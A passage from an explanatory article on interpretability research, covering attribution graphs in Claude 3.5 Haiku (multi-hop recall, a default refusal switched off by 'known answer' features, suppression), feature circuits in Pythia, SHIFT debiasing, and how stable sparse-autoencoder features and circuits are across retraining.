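| Remove "Texas" | No change | No change | "Austin" weakens |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "Austin" | "Austin" | "Sacramento" |

When the researchers inhibited "Dallas" or "say a capital", Haiku's output changed in ways that are as consistent with the independent cues as with the chain. The swap is more informative because it changes the answer while leaving "Dallas" and all its direct associations in place.

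A strong enough swap could still mislead researchers. Injecting California features at many times their usual strength might, together with "capital", make the model answer "Sacramento" even if it never used the Texas features on this prompt. Evidence from removing the middle step is therefore important, and Patel and colleagues found that this weakened the right answer in Gemma 2 2B. The lens swaps were also often small, which makes the problem less likely. In the tests on countries and companies, they changed the vector by only 1–5% of its length, and random changes of the same size worked at most 1% of the time.

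Neither the memorised link nor the independent cues explain these results well on their own, but both could still contribute. The shortcut edges from Dallas to Austin are what a memorised link would look like. In Haiku's graph, the shortcut may be partly an artefact, since training encourages CLTs to replace chains with one-step paths. For the same reason, a CLT is more likely to omit a real Texas step than to add a false one. None of the tests measures what share of the original answer came through Texas.

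In the second half of the chain, the cues "Texas" and "say a capital" each add to "say Austin". A sceptic could therefore fairly describe the whole mechanism as two lookups in a row, and the addition circuit as a memorised table with a rough estimate beside it. The disagreement is then largely about whether two lookups count as reasoning when the second uses the result of the first. Unlike a single lookup, two lookups linked in this way can combine facts that never appeared together in the training text.

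The Dallas prompt can't show that Haiku has this ability, because Dallas, Texas and Austin must often have appeared together in its training data. The citation from *Polymer* is better evidence, since the model applies the same lookup feature in a setting very different from a written sum. A more direct test would be to teach a model two new facts in separate documents and then ask it a question that needs both.

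Theory also gives a reason to expect models to reuse intermediate steps internally. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses how large a transformer must be to answer questions that chain $k$ facts together, given $N$ subjects and $R$ kinds of relation, such as "is in the state of" or "has the capital". Without written intermediate steps, either the width of the MLP must grow at least in proportion to $NR$, the total number of facts, or the dimension of the vectors must grow roughly as $R^k$, the number of different sequences of relations. With 10 kinds of relation, $R^k$ is 100 for two steps and 10,000 for four, so a separate shortcut for each sequence soon needs very large vectors. If the model can write out its intermediate steps, a single layer is enough for any number of them, with a dimension that grows only as $R \log N + k$. The analysis doesn't establish which method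 a trained model has learned.

### How the researchers chose the cases

Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for an estimated quarter of prompts, which limits the conclusions that the Haiku cases can support. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from these successes and call them "existence proofs", meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in at least one context. They describe the selection as "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can capture. They say that even in these examples, the steps they describe are only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

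The researchers tried to choose each case before running interventions on it, to avoid selecting cases because the interventions had worked. This makes the interventions a reasonably fair test of each case, but they provide little evidence of how common such chains are. The one-quarter figure measures how often the method succeeds, not how often Haiku uses intermediate steps. A prompt with a readable graph probably has a short chain that the features capture well. The remaining prompts could contain longer chains hidden in error nodes, steps that work through attention, or no chain at all.

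Studies that test every question in a set avoid part of this problem. Patel and colleagues found features for the intermediate state or country in 99 of their 100 graphs of Gemma 2 2B, so a step like Texas seems typical of how that model handles questions about capitals. But they knew in advance which intermediate step to look for, and every question had the same simple form. Nobody has comparable figures for questions like the medical one, where a reader may not know which steps to expect.

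## How features suppress one another

In the chains from Dallas to Austin and from symptoms to a diagnosis, features mainly promote one another. On other prompts, suppression determines the answer. A feature can lower the logit of a rival token, keep another feature below its threshold, or weaken a feature that was suppressing the answer.

### Lowering a rival's logit

In the 18-layer model, the basketball features that Ameisen and colleagues found on the Michael Jordan prompt raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the logit for "football". The ratio of the two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so lowering the "football" logit by 1 changes the ratio as much as raising the "basketball" logit by 1.

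Suppressing a rival raises the answer's probability more when the rival was strong. The model gives "basketball" 65%. If "football" had 20% (an invented figure), lowering its logit by 1 would raise "basketball" to 74%, while adding 1 to the "basketball" logit would raise it to 83%. If "football" had only 0.1%, lowering its logit would make almost no difference. A graph traced from the "basketball" logit alone doesn't show this kind of suppression. The negative edges appear only if "football" is also an output node, or if the target is the difference between the two logits.

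Even then, the source of the suppression may be unclear. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 also push Claude 3.5 Haiku towards "9". Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result, and the token it suppresses most is "9". This feature looks like a mechanism for holding back the premature answer, but it is uncertain whether it matters much in the original model, because its effect in the graph is weak and the strongest negative inputs to "9" come from error nodes.

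### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-studied case of one feature keeping another below its threshold involves questions that a model can't answer. When a prompt isn't formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is a guess because Batkin is an invented person. When a user asks which sport he plays, Haiku instead apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him.

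Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of this apology, "I". Features related to sport promote the names of sports, but a parallel path outweighs them. At its centre are "can't answer" features, which are also active in other conversations where the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. They have two main sources:

- **"Assistant" features.** These are active on almost any prompt in the conversation format, so they promote "can't answer" whatever the question is.
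- **"Unknown name" features.** The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate these, so any name may activate them unless something else intervenes. The label comes from their role in the graph. In ordinary text they are active on surnames in general.

Haiku therefore seems to decline by default and to answer only when something suppresses the default. The researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan and traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features to find what suppresses them. Most of the suppression came from features for Jordan and from "known answer" features, which are active when a user asks about something the model probably knows. The Jordan features also promote the "known answer" features.

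The following invented numbers show how the switch could work for a single "can't answer" feature with a threshold of zero:

| Source of input | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistant" features | 4 | 4 |
| "Unknown name" features | 2 | 0 |
| "Known answer" features | 0 | −5 |
| Michael Jordan features | 0 | −3 |
| Total input | 6 | −4 |
| Activation | 6 | 0 |

On the Jordan prompt, the feature's activation is 0 whether its total input is −4 or −40. Halving the contribution of the "known answer" features would raise the total from −4 to only −1.5, leaving the feature inactive. Removing that contribution would raise the total to 1 and activate the feature. A small intervention can therefore miss suppression that a larger one reveals. In Haiku, some of the "can't answer" features were inactive on the Jordan prompt, and the others were weaker than on the Batkin prompt.

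### Changing the switch in both directions

Before any intervention, Haiku gives "I" a probability of 99.7% on the Batkin prompt and "Basketball" 99.9% on the Jordan prompt. Lindsey and colleagues changed each of the three groups on both prompts. The multiples in this table are relative to the group's highest activation on the unchanged prompts:

| Prompt | Group changed | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
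| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | "Chess" 51%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | "Chess" 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | "Chess" 88% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | "Basketball" 99% |

Activating the "known answer" features weakened both the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, as the graph predicts, and made Haiku name a sport for a person who doesn't exist. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt made the model express uncertainty about a fact it knows well. These results are good evidence that the "known answer" features can switch off the refusal.

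The last row doesn't fit. Suppressing the "unknown name" features on the Batkin prompt removed the refusal, but activating them on the Jordan prompt didn't produce one, and stronger interventions disrupted the model before it refused. One possible reason is that the "known answer" features were still active, and they suppress "can't answer" both directly and through "unknown name". In the invented example, adding 2 from "unknown name" on the Jordan prompt would raise the total only from −4 to −2. But the researchers had expected an effect at 20 times the usual activation. The path from "unknown name" to "can't answer" may be weaker than the diagram suggests.

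As in many other case studies, the interventions also had to be strong. Every successful change in the table is at least five times the features' highest normal activation.

### A paper credited to the wrong person

A default refusal can also switch off when it shouldn't. When a user asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who carried out the study, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

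The graph for the Batson question resembles the one for Batkin. "Assistant" and "unknown name" features promote "can't answer", and the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt are all inactive. The researchers then activated the "known answer" features at two strengths. At 5 times their reference activation, Haiku responded that Batson had written several papers but still didn't give a title. At 15 times, it made up a book called "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business.

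On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" features were active without intervention, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these "known answer" features strongly enough, the other two groups became more active and Haiku declined to name a paper. Its refusal still stated that Karpathy had written many influential papers and asked which field the user meant. The intervention stopped Haiku from giving a title without removing its recognition of the name.

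The "known answer" features probably respond partly to whether a person's name is familiar to the model, not only to whether the model has learned the fact in question. Jordan and Karpathy are both familiar names to Haiku, but it has learned Jordan's sport and not Karpathy's papers. This would explain why Haiku gave a false title instead of its default refusal. It doesn't explain why Haiku produced that particular title, except that it was a plausible guess for someone in Karpathy's field, or how often invented answers arise this way.

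### Known and unknown entities in other models

Four months before the Haiku study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for SAE features that, across all four types, were active on one group but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

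In the chat version of that model, adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the residual stream made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

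The SAEs were trained on the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, but their features still affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the later training reused an existing ability to recognise names. Haiku's behaviour is consistent with this, since it declines to name a sport in a conversation but guesses one when the prompt isn't a conversation.

Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect that the Haiku graphs can't show. Some attention heads in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at the entity's last token reduced this attention even when the model knew the entity. A feature may therefore suppress an answer by reducing how much of the needed information is copied, without a negative edge to any later feature.

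Ferrando and colleagues used large interventions, about twice the length of the residual stream's vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the features also work at ordinary strengths. They paired questions about known and unknown entities, and copied the feature's value from one question into the other. Let $B(c, z)$ be how often the model declines question $c$ when the feature has value $z$. With $c_0$ for the known entity, $c_1$ for the unknown one, and $z_0$ and $z_1$ for the feature's natural values on them, the share of the difference that the feature reproduces is

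$$\rho = \frac{B(c_0, z_1) - B(c_0, z_0)}{B(c_1, z_1) - B(c_0, z_0)}$$

Suppose the model declines 20% of questions about known entities and 80% about unknown ones. If copying the "unknown" value into the first group raises refusals to 23%, then $\rho$ is 3/60, or 0.05.

Che and Li confirmed that the "unknown" feature separates known from unknown entities and that strong steering causes refusals. But setting the feature to values within its natural range barely changed how often the model declined, and copying either feature's value transferred only a small part of the difference between known and unknown entities. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate direction linked to refusing instructions, so the method was sensitive enough.

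The researchers also tested a direction built without an SAE, using the difference between the average activity on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value had a strong effect but removing it had a weak one, which could happen if other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value had a stronger effect than copying it in, which could happen if the direction works only together with something else.

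These results also weaken the case for the Haiku circuit, because the published interventions on its "known answer" features used at least five times the reference activation. The circuit still has support from observations at normal strength, since the "can't answer" features were weaker on the Jordan prompt and received negative inputs from the "known answer" features in the graph. A more decisive test would copy the "known answer" activations from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt without amplifying them. If the model still refused, these features would be at most one part of the mechanism that determines whether it answers or refuses.

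Other models may not have a default refusal of this kind. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama model declined 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, while a Qwen model declined 1.7%. The Qwen model's low rate gives no reason to assume a default refusal, though it could have one that other features nearly always suppress. Che and Li also mention a replication on Qwen by Vicentino (2026), in which steering a single feature didn't improve calibration and removing several features increased false answers.

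Recognising a name, knowing the answer and declining to answer may also be partly separate inside a model. In the Llama model, a classifier trained on internal activity predicted wrong answers and refusals about 25 percentage points better than was possible from the prompt's text alone. Without the refusals, the advantage was still about 21 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the model tried to answer.

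Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in an earlier Gemma chat model. One feature, which in ordinary text is active on phrases about undisclosed or undetermined facts, tended to have a different activation on questions the model was about to get right than on ones it was about to get wrong. Given one question of each kind, comparing the feature's activations correctly identified which was which about 73% of the time. A model can contain some sign that its answer is wrong and still give that answer, which would be possible if the gate were based mainly on recognising names.

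### Suppressing a suppressor

A feature can promote an answer by suppressing another feature that suppresses that answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Haiku's completion of "The opposite of 'small' is". Features for an English opening quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on English words for "large". They promote these words indirectly, by suppressing features that promote "large" in some languages and suppress it in English. The strongest negative edge from one quotation-mark feature leads to a feature that promotes the word in Romance languages, such as French, and suppresses it in most others, especially English.

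Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Romance-language feature would have an activation of 5 without the English quotation mark, and that each unit of activation lowers the English "large" logit by 0.4. The feature would then lower the logit by 2.0. If the quotation mark reduces the feature's activation by 3, the feature lowers the logit by only 0.8, so the quotation mark has raised the logit by 1.2. The quotation mark can raise the logit by at most 2.0 this way, because the feature no longer lowers it once its activation reaches zero.

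Lindsey and colleagues take this arrangement as one sign that English is Haiku's default output language. Features shared across languages promote English words for "large" more directly than their equivalents in other languages, so answering an English prompt mainly requires suppressing the features for other languages.

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together produce a toxic gas. Its graph for this refusal has features for warning the user, but the "Assistant" features and the refusal context suppress them. The researchers suspect that training taught the model to apologise and decline where a warning would also have been suitable. If so, weakening the refusal features should release the warning features and make a warning more likely.

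### Why graphs miss suppression

The standard graph includes only active features, so a feature that others have fully suppressed has no node. The graph for "Basketball" can therefore show why Haiku answers with basketball rather than another sport without showing why it didn't refuse. Adding the missing node wouldn't be enough, because a feature with zero activation has only zero outgoing edges, and pruning would remove it again.

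A suppressed feature's incoming edges can still be informative, because researchers can calculate them whether or not their total exceeds the threshold. In the invented Jordan example, the edges would be +4 from "Assistant", −5 from "known answer" and −3 from the Jordan features. To find these edges, researchers have to trace backwards from the suppressed feature rather than from the output token, so they must already know which feature to trace.

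Suppression is also easy to misread when every feature involved is active. Influence, the measure used for pruning, ignores signs. If one path adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, they cancel out, but both still count as important. A chain of two suppressing edges can also have the same influence as a chain of two promoting edges, or a chain with one of each. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values, but that would remove suppression from the calculation. Each edge in the graph keeps its sign, so a reader has to check the signs one by one along a path.

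Averaging over many prompts can also miss suppression if connections are weighted by how often both features are active together. When one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so their connection gets little or no weight even if it is strong.

### Finding the missing features

Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as the Jordan and Batkin prompts, and examining every feature that is active on at least one of them. They expect such comparisons to be central to much future work on circuits. Comparing prompts narrows tens of millions of inactive features to a manageable list of candidates.

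However, a feature can be inactive on one prompt because something suppresses it or because nothing promotes it, and the researcher has to check its inputs to tell which. The prompts may also differ in unintended ways. For example, "Batkin" consists of two tokens, and a feature might respond to the split instead of to the unfamiliar name. The method also misses any feature that others suppress on both prompts, and it requires someone to think of the right contrast.

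A researcher who already suspects that a particular feature is involved can add it to the graph and trace its inputs. This works well for testing an idea, but it loses one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, their ability to reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a more automatic search, which would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features then switch on. They call such features "one ablation away" from being active. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 tests. Some of the features found this way would probably be irrelevant, since even a single change can alter which features are active for reasons unrelated to the answer.

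The search would also miss suppression by two groups when either one is enough to keep a feature inactive. Suppose two independent groups each contribute −5 to a feature that receives +4 from elsewhere. Its total input is −6, and removing either group raises it only to −1. The feature stays inactive in both tests, although removing the two groups together would activate it. Testing every pair would reveal this suppression, but 4,700 features form about 11 million pairs.

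## From one prompt to a whole task

An attribution graph can explain why a model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has", but it can't show that the model treats other sentences the same way. To support a claim about a whole task, researchers average effects over many prompts, examine the fixed connections between features, or check whether a circuit reappears on new prompts and after retraining.

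### Averaging over pairs of prompts

Marks and colleagues released their method for whole tasks in 2024 and published it in 2025. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers. They then collected pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and chose a metric that measures the model's preference between two answers:

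$$m(x) = \log P(\text{"are"} \mid x) - \log P(\text{"is"} \mid x)$$

This number equals the gap between the two logits. A feature's indirect effect is how much the metric changes when the feature takes its value from the other prompt:

$$IE = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt given to the model, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the feature's activation on the other prompt. Suppose the metric is −2 on "The teacher" and rises to −0.5 when one feature is set to its value on "The teachers". The feature's indirect effect is then 1.5. This effect covers every later route from the feature to the output, including changes in where heads attend, which an ordinary attribution graph leaves out.

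An exact measurement needs a separate run of the model for each feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, by multiplying each feature's change by the slope of the metric:

$$IE \approx \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that the slope stays the same as the activation changes. If the metric is max(0, *a* − 3) and *a* rises from 2 to 6, the true effect is 3. Attribution patching gives 0 because the slope at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope over ten points between the two values. Eight of these points lie above 3, so the average slope is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

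Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, since the model was small enough to make the extra computation practical.

The SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance in the model's activity, so the circuits also include error nodes, which have their own indirect effects.

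Finally, the researchers averaged each node's effect over all the pairs and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value. They selected edges in a similar way. If all the prompts followed one template, each token position had its own nodes. Otherwise, they summed a feature's effects over all positions before averaging. Positive and negative effects cancel in the average, so a feature that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half drops out, even though it matters on every prompt.

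### Subject-verb agreement

The main test covered four kinds of sentence, two of which put a phrase between the subject and its verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". The researchers found the circuits using one set of sentences and checked them on another.

The faithfulness test sets everything outside the circuit to its average value. Fewer than 100 feature and error nodes preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb, whereas preserving half of it required about 1,500 neurons. The completeness test ablates the circuit itself. Removing a few feature and error nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while getting the same result with neurons required removing hundreds. Arora and colleagues later found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits by changing how they measured and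 traced neurons, so the large gap came partly from the method.

Two choices also made the feature circuits look better. The faithfulness test started at layer 2, because features in the first layers respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones. The circuits included error nodes, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The circuit the researchers labelled by hand is much less complete. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and these gave a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause. Attention then moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form.

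The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its features with this one. This is evidence that the two grammatical constructions share a mechanism. The overlap with the circuits for the other two kinds of sentence is smaller.

An average can also combine mechanisms that never work together. When Marks and colleagues automatically grouped thousands of text passages by the model's internal activity, one group consisted of passages where the next word was "to". Its circuit contained two separate mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and one for phrases like "They asked us to", where an object comes before "to". Someone who saw only the averaged circuit might think the model uses both mechanisms on every sentence.

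### Removing irrelevant features from a classifier

The same researchers used a circuit to correct a classifier, with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, they trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activity to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

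The circuit behind the classifier's decisions had 67 features. The researchers read passages where each feature was active, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and set them to zero. One of these features responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The 2024 version of the study gives these accuracies:

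| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the original set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups. SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data without using any labelled examples that separated profession from gender.

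To check the human judgments, the researchers used the balanced labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those features gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession. The human judgments were therefore good enough to guide a useful edit, although an edit can succeed without a full account of how the classifier works.

A later Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports experiments in which SAEs were unnecessary on this dataset. This is plausible because many features in the circuit detected gendered pronouns and names, which are visible in the text. The post mainly criticizes the dataset, so SHIFT might still be useful where the unwanted signal is harder to see.

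Researchers have since found feature circuits in larger models. The published version of the study added Gemma 2 2B. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs only at intervals along the residual stream and replaces the threshold with a learned mask, which keeps or removes each feature. Unlike the threshold, which scores features one by one, the mask can account for how they work together. One resulting circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The drawback of spacing out the SAEs is that several layers of computation between two of them become a single step.

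### Connections that hold on every prompt

Unlike an averaged circuit, virtual weights do not depend on the chosen prompts. The virtual weight $V_{st}$ is the dot product of the direction that feature $s$ writes and the direction that a later feature $t$ reads. In principle, researchers could use these weights to draw one map for all prompts, but it would lack the connections between token positions, which depend on attention.

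The larger difficulty is interference. Because features far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, a feature for Portuguese law might have a large virtual weight to a feature that promotes the names of games. If the two are never active at the same token, the connection has no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a game-name feature in their 18-layer model, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

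Their correction weights each connection by how the features behave on real text. The expected residual attribution is

$$V^{ERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations, and the average runs over all tokens. The term $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This measure favours targets that are active often. A variant removes most of that advantage by dividing by the target's average activation:

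$$V^{TWERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

In an invented example, the target is "say Austin", which has an activation of 4 on 10 of 1,000 tokens:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activity | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.5 | 5 on 8 of the target's 10 tokens | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| "Portuguese law" | 0.9 | Never active with the target | 0 | 0 |
| "The answer is a river" | −1.5 | 6 on 50 tokens, where it keeps the target at zero | 0 | 0 |

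The correction rightly removes "Portuguese law", even though it has a larger virtual weight than "Texas". It also removes the river feature, which has a strong and real effect on the model, so complete suppression and irrelevance give the same result after the correction.

Restricting the domain avoids much of this trouble. For addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues examined only the features that were active on the 10,000 sums they had used to check their labels. This excludes irrelevant features, such as those for Portuguese law. A feature suppressed by another on some sums is still included if it is active on others, so the negative weight between the two stays visible.

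Within this set, virtual weights connect features for the individual numbers to lookup features, and lookup features to features for the sum, in the same order as in the graph for 36+59. The researchers could also compare each connection with the exact sums on which both features were active, because all the inputs can be listed, which is true of few other tasks.

### Retraining the features

A circuit that holds across many prompts could still depend on the particular dictionary of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order. They differed only in the seed that set their random starting values.

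The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner's. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

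Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Yet the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A clear description therefore doesn't show that another training run would produce the same feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what distinguishes the features that reappear. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model and dictionary differed, and the test compared only the writing directions.

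The unstable features mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions mentioned phrases more often.

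Longer training didn't solve the problem. The unstable share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Although the individual directions of unstable features changed between runs, together they occupied much the same region of the model's activity each time, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They created 80 features with directions spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE covered the plane with a different set of directions.

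This suggests comparing groups of features instead of matching them one to one. If one dictionary has three "Texas" features and a retrained dictionary has four different ones, the step from Dallas to Texas may still be the same. Researchers can test this by tracing the prompt again and intervening on the new group.

Neither study measured how much of a circuit survives retraining. If the features in a 20-node circuit were typical of the Llama SAEs, only about six would have a counterpart after retraining. The share may be higher in real circuits, since pruning favours influential features, which tend to be more stable. The most direct evidence comes from small SAEs on Pythia-70M. Li rewrote one seed's attribution graph using combinations of another seed's features. This recovered 85% of the first graph's squared edge weight, but only 47% when the second graph kept just its active features.

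These results are for SAEs, but most features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoders also did not reappear after retraining. Graphs built from transcoders therefore need the same check.

Building a more stable dictionary may take less work than checking every circuit. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The method requires several training runs, and nobody has yet reported attribution graphs based on such a dictionary.

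### One behaviour, several circuits over time

The circuit can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M with different seeds in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). They used neurons and attention heads, so their results don't depend on a dictionary of features.

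All the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but their circuits kept changing after that. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% at step 2,000 of 143,000 and 91.7% at the end. The number of neurons needed at the subject generally fell until about halfway through training, though it rose again in two models after disruptions in training. In every model, a few attention heads carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the end of the prompt, but no model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer did this early in training, but by step 18,000 the leading head was one two layers earlier.

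For the final Pythia-1B, the researchers built a circuit of 18 neurons and this one head. They measured its necessity and sufficiency:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

$G_b$ is the log-probability gap in favour of the right verb on the original sentence, and $G_s$ is the gap between the same two verbs when the subject changes number. $G_{\text{avg}}$ is the gap after the researchers set the circuit to its average activity, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after they set it to its values from the sentence with the other subject. On sentences like "The key to the cabinet", $G_b$ was 3.48 and $G_s$ was −3.48. $G_{\text{avg}}$ was 0.76, so the necessity was 78%, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ was −2.29, so the sufficiency was 83%.

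The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on others:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This is unusually good evidence that a circuit extends beyond the prompts used to find it. But the circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb to the template. They also made a series of judgment calls in choosing its parts. Another head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the same information.

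### When "the model does X by Y" is justified

The words "on this prompt" can go only when researchers have tested the mechanism on prompts they didn't use to find it. Different claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "On this prompt, the model uses Y" | A graph, and interventions in the original model that affect later steps and the answer |
| "Y contributes to X on average" | An effect on held-out prompts from the same template |
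| "The model does X mostly by Y" | Necessity and sufficiency on new templates and natural text, with results for individual prompts and known failures |
| "Models of this kind do X by Y" | The same tests on models trained from different seeds |

A claim that names particular features also needs a test with a second dictionary or with neurons. Results for individual prompts matter because an average of 80% could mean that Y accounts for most of the behaviour on every prompt, or that it accounts for all of it on four prompts in five and none on the fifth. The claim should also specify the model version, since further training can move the same behaviour to other heads.

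By this standard, Yao and colleagues can say that the final Pythia-1B carries a subject's number to the verb mostly through one attention head, at least in the constructions they tested, but they can't say this of the model at step 2,000. The evidence on Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is more mixed. Its lookup features' activity on all 10,000 sums supports a general account of when they are active, but the interventions on 36+59 show what they contribute to that sum only.

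## Longer and open-ended answers

Every task in the previous section ends in a single token, such as "is" or "are", which researchers can score by comparing two logits. Most of what people ask language models to write is longer. A letter or a page of advice has hundreds of tokens, and the model could write it well in many ways.

### How the work grows

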